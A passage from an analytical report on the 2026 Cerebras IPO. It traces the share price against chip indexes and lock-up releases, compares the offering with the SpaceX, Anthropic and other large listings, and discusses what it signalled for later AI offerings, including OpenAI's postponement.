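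| 23 June, after hours | about $202 | +9% |
| 24 June, during trading | below $185 | below |
| 20–21 August, founders' sales | about $206 | +11% |
| 29 September, an executive's sale | $204.04 | +10% |
| October, one closing price | $166.43 | −10% |
| 11 November | about $102 | −45% |
| 20 November, close | $82.67 | −55% |
| 30 November, close | $99.56 | −46% |
| 1 December, 10:40 a.m. | $126.11 | −32% |

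The shares closed at about $224 on 23 June, 28% below their first close, before Cerebras had reported any results. The fall is best understood as a correction of a first-day price that the small float had inflated. The rest of the market can't explain it, because the index of chip shares had reached its record on 22 June. Insiders' sales can't explain it either, because the lock-up had released only 5 million shares.

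The causes of the drop on 24 June are harder to separate. Investors had just seen the margin forecast, but they also knew that insiders would be able to sell up to 27.7 million shares from the next day, increasing the number free to trade by as much as 70%.

The release of locked-up shares was probably not the main reason the price fell over the following months. Between late June and mid-September, the number of shares holders could sell rose from 67 million to 147 million. Yet on 29 September the price was slightly higher than it had been just after the June report, even though chip shares in general had fallen 14% from their record. The price might have risen further without the releases.

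The worst losses came in October and November, when Cerebras shares fell by 51% and the chip index by about 25%. If the shares had matched the index, they would have ended November at about $152. But shares in young companies that lose money usually swing more than the market. If Cerebras shares moved twice as far as the index, the market alone would have taken them to about $101, almost exactly where they ended the month. Nobody can know the right multiple from half a year of trading, so the market explains between half of the autumn's decline and nearly all of it.

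Two other events could account for the rest of the fall. Nvidia's Ultrafast announcement on 1 October raised doubts about OpenAI's future orders. On 9 November the lock-up expired on the last and largest batch of insiders' shares. Two days later Cerebras was 45% below its offer price. But Nvidia, which had no lock-up and was highly profitable, was itself about 29% below its peak.

The third-quarter results did not cause the November low. The shares jumped when Cerebras published them, and InTickers recorded a price of $108.72 around 15 November. By 20 November the shares had lost another quarter of their value, and the chip index was 43% below its record.

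The announcement of a partnership between Cerebras and Nvidia lifted Cerebras's share price on 1 December. Tom O'Malley of Barclays, one of the banks that sold the shares in May, wrote that the deal was "further disproving the view that the product is a flash in the pan", quoted by Inquisitr. The companies disclosed no financial terms, so the announcement is better evidence for the technology than for any revenue forecast. *Cerebras-Aktie* (2026), published by the German site Finanzen.net the next day, questioned whether the jump could outweigh the company's losses and its dependence on a few customers.

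Analysts had become more cautious too. Their median price target was $207, according to BNN Bloomberg, whereas the average in August had been about $300. The shares still cost 53 times the profit analysts expected over the next 12 months, compared with 25 times for AMD and about 10 times for Nvidia.

### Compared with other new listings

Cerebras did much worse than the average new listing since 2010, which trailed similar companies by about nine percentage points in its first year, according to Ritter's figures. The chip index fell by about 19% between early May and the end of November, while Cerebras fell by 46% from its offer price and 68% from its first close. In little more than half a year, it trailed the index by roughly 27 points measured from the offer price, or 49 points measured from the first close.

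Few investors received shares at the $185 offer price, so the first close of $311.07 is the fairer starting point for most of them. Someone who bought at that close was still down 59% after the jump on 1 December.

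## What the listing showed about the market for other AI offerings

When Cerebras priced its shares in May 2026, news outlets called the offering the year's largest IPO and the largest US technology IPO since Uber, the ride-hailing company, went public in 2019. It remained the year's largest for 29 days, until a larger IPO overtook it. Rivian, an electric car maker, also had a larger IPO after Uber's, so the claim about technology IPOs is true only if Rivian isn't counted as a technology company.

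### What the record claims counted

Bloomberg called the Cerebras offering "the year's largest IPO" without naming a country, while Velazquez (2026), in *Cerebras Raises Billions in 2026's Largest U.S. IPO*, limited the claim to the United States and to the year so far. Both claims rank companies by the money they raised, not by their valuation. The record was easy to take because few large companies had listed early in the year. According to Renaissance Capital's *1Q 2026 US IPO Market Review* (2026), 34 companies listed in the first quarter and raised $9.9 billion between them, and only one, the electrical equipment maker Forgent, raised more than $1 billion.

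This table compares the offering with earlier and later ones. The amounts exclude over-allotment shares, except perhaps for SK hynix, a South Korean memory chip maker.

| Company | Listed in the US | Money raised | More than Cerebras? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | May 2019 | about $8 billion | Yes |
| Rivian | November 2021 | $11.9 billion | Yes |
| Arm | September 2023 | $4.9 billion | No |
| CoreWeave | March 2025 | $1.5 billion | No |
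| Medline | December 2025 | over $6 billion | Yes |
| Cerebras | May 2026 | $5.55 billion | |
| SpaceX | June 2026 | $75 billion | Yes |
| SK hynix | July 2026 | $26.5 billion | Yes |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | $81.3 billion | Yes |

SiliconANGLE (2026) overlooked Rivian and Arm when it named Uber as the last company to have raised more than Cerebras, and the software company Snowflake as the largest listing in between. Ritter's figures for money left on the table imply that Rivian raised $11.9 billion by selling about 153 million shares at $78. Arm, a British chip designer, raised more than Snowflake when it listed in New York.

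The Next Web's *Cerebras raises $5.55bn in the biggest US tech IPO since Snowflake* (2026) made a different comparison, which understates the relative size of the Cerebras offering. "Biggest since" normally implies that the earlier offering was larger, but Snowflake raised less. The article's $3.8 billion figure for Snowflake also appears to include over-allotment shares, while its Cerebras figure does not. Without those shares, Snowflake raised about $3.4 billion.

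The word "technology" matters because Medline, which sells hospital supplies, also had a large offering. DFIN (2026), which helps companies prepare their filings, called it the largest since 2021, and IB Interview Questions, a training site for bankers, put it at more than $6 billion. That figure excludes Medline's over-allotment shares, so it isn't directly comparable with Cerebras's total of $6.38 billion, which includes them.

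SpaceX's IPO on 11 June raised $75 billion, more than 13 times as much as Cerebras's, and broke the world record held by the oil company Saudi Aramco, according to The Business Times' *SpaceX IPO raises US$75 billion in biggest debut of all time* (2026). SK hynix followed in July. Renaissance Capital's *July IPO Market Update* (2026) counted it among the month's IPOs, although its shares already traded in South Korea.

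Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, then passed SpaceX's total in November. Excluding over-allotment shares, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion and SpaceX raised $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's total rose to $93.5 billion after its banks used their option to buy extra shares. Even if SpaceX's banks had bought the customary 15% extra, SpaceX would have raised $86.3 billion.

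Renaissance Capital's podcast *IPO Winners & Losers* (2026) called the Cerebras offering the largest AI IPO ever. How long it held that record depends on whether SpaceX counts as an AI company. SpaceX had merged with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, a few months before its own listing.

### Why investors read one listing as a test for the next

A few investors set a private company's valuation, and they often negotiate special rights along with the price. A listing adds the judgement of thousands of buyers, including funds that can't buy private shares. If these buyers readily take up one large AI offering, the owners of the next AI company to list have some reason to expect the same.

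A listing also gives bankers a price-to-sales ratio that they can apply, with adjustments, to a similar company. At the offer price, Cerebras's diluted value was about 73 times its annualized first-quarter revenue. *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and grew by 47% from the second quarter to the third, which implies about $17 billion for the third quarter. Applying Cerebras's ratio to that third-quarter revenue, also annualized, would have valued Anthropic at about $5 trillion in November.

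Anthropic sold its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). This was about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Cerebras still traded at about 36 times on 30 November, after its shares had fallen. The two businesses were evidently too different to value at the same multiple.

What the banks learned from the Cerebras offering probably applies better to Anthropic's. Morgan Stanley helped lead both offerings, and Citigroup, Barclays and UBS worked on both. Their staff saw which funds ordered Cerebras shares and up to what price. They could use that when advising Anthropic on the size of its sale, though a fund that wanted Cerebras shares in May might not want Anthropic shares in November.

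### Why Cerebras was a weak test

The Cerebras sale was too small to measure demand for a much larger one. Genuine demand for $20 billion of its shares at the offer price would have been almost four times the supply, enough to raise the price sharply, but would have covered only a quarter of Anthropic's offering. The reported order book of more than $111 billion is not a reliable measure of that demand, because funds had inflated their orders.

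| | Cerebras | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base offering | $5.55 billion | $75 billion | $81.3 billion |
| Share of the company sold | 14% | about 4% | about 5% |
| First-day gain | 68% | 19% | 17% |

A small float probably helped push up Cerebras's share price, but these figures suggest that a float's size in dollars matters more than the percentage of the company sold. SpaceX and Anthropic sold much smaller percentages, yet their shares rose far less. Three offerings are too few to prove this, particularly as Anthropic listed in a weaker market.

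Cerebras also benefited from a rush into chip shares. Intel, AMD and Micron had each risen by more than 80% in the month before Cerebras listed, according to SiliconANGLE. Investors who wanted a newly listed AI chip specialist had few other options. When SK hynix listed in July, it sold almost five times as much stock as Cerebras had, which gave investors another way to bet on AI hardware.

The largest difference is that Cerebras sells computing, while Anthropic and OpenAI buy it. A shortage of computing lets Cerebras charge more but raises the AI developers' costs, and a fall in computing prices would have the opposite effect. All three companies gain if people use more AI, so their shares may well rise and fall together, but a high share price for Cerebras is not direct evidence of Anthropic's or OpenAI's future profits.

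### What people expected in May and what followed

*Cerebras IPO nearly doubles on Nasdaq debut* (Batycka, 2026) described the debut as a bellwether for a wave of AI listings, with SpaceX and OpenAI planning to go public later in the year. Channelchek's *Cerebras Systems Explodes Out of the Gate* called it a new benchmark for AI investment. Renaissance Capital was more cautious on its podcast, noting that Cerebras faced an immediate test once its shares were trading.

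More money followed, as the optimists had predicted. In the second quarter, 48 companies raised $104.9 billion, according to Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Market 2Q 2026 Quarterly Review* (2026). Without SpaceX, the total was about $30 billion, three times as much as in the first quarter. By early September, the total for the year without SpaceX was $71 billion, according to Renaissance Capital's *Fall 2026 US IPO Preview* (2026). US IPOs raised $44.0 billion in all of 2025.

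The Cerebras offering could hardly have affected SpaceX's decision to list. Cerebras priced its shares only four weeks before SpaceX's sale, and a company needs months to prepare its accounts and answer the SEC's questions, so SpaceX must have started long before Cerebras went public. The reception Cerebras got could still have affected the price SpaceX asked or encouraged it to keep to its timetable.

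The IPO market had cooled by July. Eight companies went public that month, compared with a ten-year average of 20, and Renaissance Capital blamed fears about AI spending and the war with Iran. An index of recently listed companies fell 14%. Csquare, which runs data centres, still had one of the month's larger listings.

Companies can submit draft filings to the SEC confidentially, so some may have given up plans to list that summer without the public knowing. A count of completed AI listings may therefore make the market look more welcoming than it was. Advisers interviewed by ION Analytics in September were cautiously positive. One lawyer described the market as open "but not for all industries", and an accountant said some companies were asking whether they could list in 2026 instead of 2027.

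### Anthropic's offering

Anthropic was the first big AI developer to list on its own. It published its registration on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026). An amendment on 10 November proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Eight days later, Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026).

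*Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, much of it because of a single charge. Relative to the size of the business, this one-off charge was even larger than the gain that gave Cerebras a profit for 2025.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50 and closed just above $97. Buyers at the opening price had lost about 13% by the close, compared with 11% for Cerebras. Anthropic had sold its shares for roughly $14 billion less than they were worth at that close. This shortfall was nearly four times as large as Cerebras's, but much smaller as a proportion of the money raised.

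Anthropic also sold $26.0 billion of non-voting shares privately at the same price of $83 a share. The buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an affiliate of TSMC, according to Anthropic (2026). They supplied 22% of the $119.5 billion raised in the two sales. All of them make chips or sell computing, so they stand to earn back some of the money if Anthropic spends it on AI hardware. Their purchases are therefore weaker evidence of what the shares are worth than purchases by investors with nothing to sell to Anthropic.

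This reverses the arrangement at Cerebras, which gave its customers warrants for shares at almost no cost, whereas Anthropic's suppliers paid full price. Both arrangements still tie a buyer and seller of computing together through shares, which leaves outsiders less sure how much each side would have paid in an ordinary sale.

### OpenAI's postponement

OpenAI had filed for an IPO by early July, according to ION Analytics' *US IPO markets enter 2H soaring on AI optimism* (2026), but it did not list in 2026. Its executives gave several accounts of the timing:

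- In late June, Altman was reportedly considering a delay until 2027 to hold out for a valuation of $1 trillion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*.
- In August, finance chief Sarah Friar told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, as Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, reported.
- In September, Altman ruled out 2026 because of work on safety and alignment, calling it an "ill-advised moment" to go public, according to Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*.
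- In November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expected the company to be ready in 2027, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*.

These reasons can all be true, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. The first report of a delay appeared on 29 June, five days after Cerebras fell below its offer price, but it linked the delay to OpenAI's own valuation. Cerebras was also back above $200 in late August, three weeks before Altman ruled out a 2026 offering.

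In September, OpenAI sought $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By 1 December it had lowered that to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because too few investors were interested, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). This suggests that demand for AI shares did not far exceed supply, at least at the price OpenAI wanted, contrary to what Altman said in the week of Anthropic's listing.

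The delay mattered to Cerebras more as news about a customer that pays its bills partly with investors' money than as news about the IPO market.

### Whether the fall in Cerebras shares changed later terms

The price of Anthropic's shares is the best evidence that the fall in Cerebras shares did little harm to other offerings. Cerebras shares were trading at nearly half below their offer price by 11 November, yet a week later Anthropic sold more shares than it had first proposed, at a price above its range. Excluding the new money from the November sales, Anthropic's valuation rose by about 40% from $965 billion in May, while Cerebras shares lost most of their first-day value.

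Anthropic's banks raised their offer price much less than Cerebras's did. PwC, the accounting firm, put the Cerebras offer price more than 50% above the first range, according to CFO Dive (2026), which is true of the middle of the range but not the top. Anthropic's price was 12% above the middle of its first range. The banks might have learned from Cerebras to set a more realistic range at the start, or they might have had little room to raise the price of such a large sale. SpaceX was also a more recent and far closer comparison for an offering of that size.

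It is also unclear whether the Cerebras lock-up influenced Anthropic's. Anthropic let staff sell 10% of their shares on the first day and set later dates for further sales, much as Cerebras had done. Unlike the Cerebras offering, Anthropic's also included shares from existing holders, who sold 23.6 million and received about $2.0 billion at the offer price. A journalist at The Information drew a lesson for Anthropic's employees from the Cerebras lock-up, but there is no public evidence that Anthropic chose its terms for that reason. Early sales by staff also had a precedent at Airbnb, which allowed some in its first days of trading in 2020.

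An early fall in a company's share price may be a better guide to that company's prospects than to those of the next one to list. CFO Dive cited an analysis of 50 prominent US IPOs since 2010, which found that shares falling below the offer price within two months later did worse than the rest, although most still gained. Cerebras shares fell below their offer price in less than six weeks.

By November, commentators were describing Anthropic's listing in the same terms they had used for Cerebras's. ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026) called it a major test for the AI boom, and Callie Cox of the investment firm Plancorp called it a "barometer" of investors' appetite. Jack Selby, who runs the venture firm Copper Sky, warned that a weak offering could hurt sentiment towards AI. The offering was strong, but the main US share indexes fell to seven-month lows that day on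 worries about AI.
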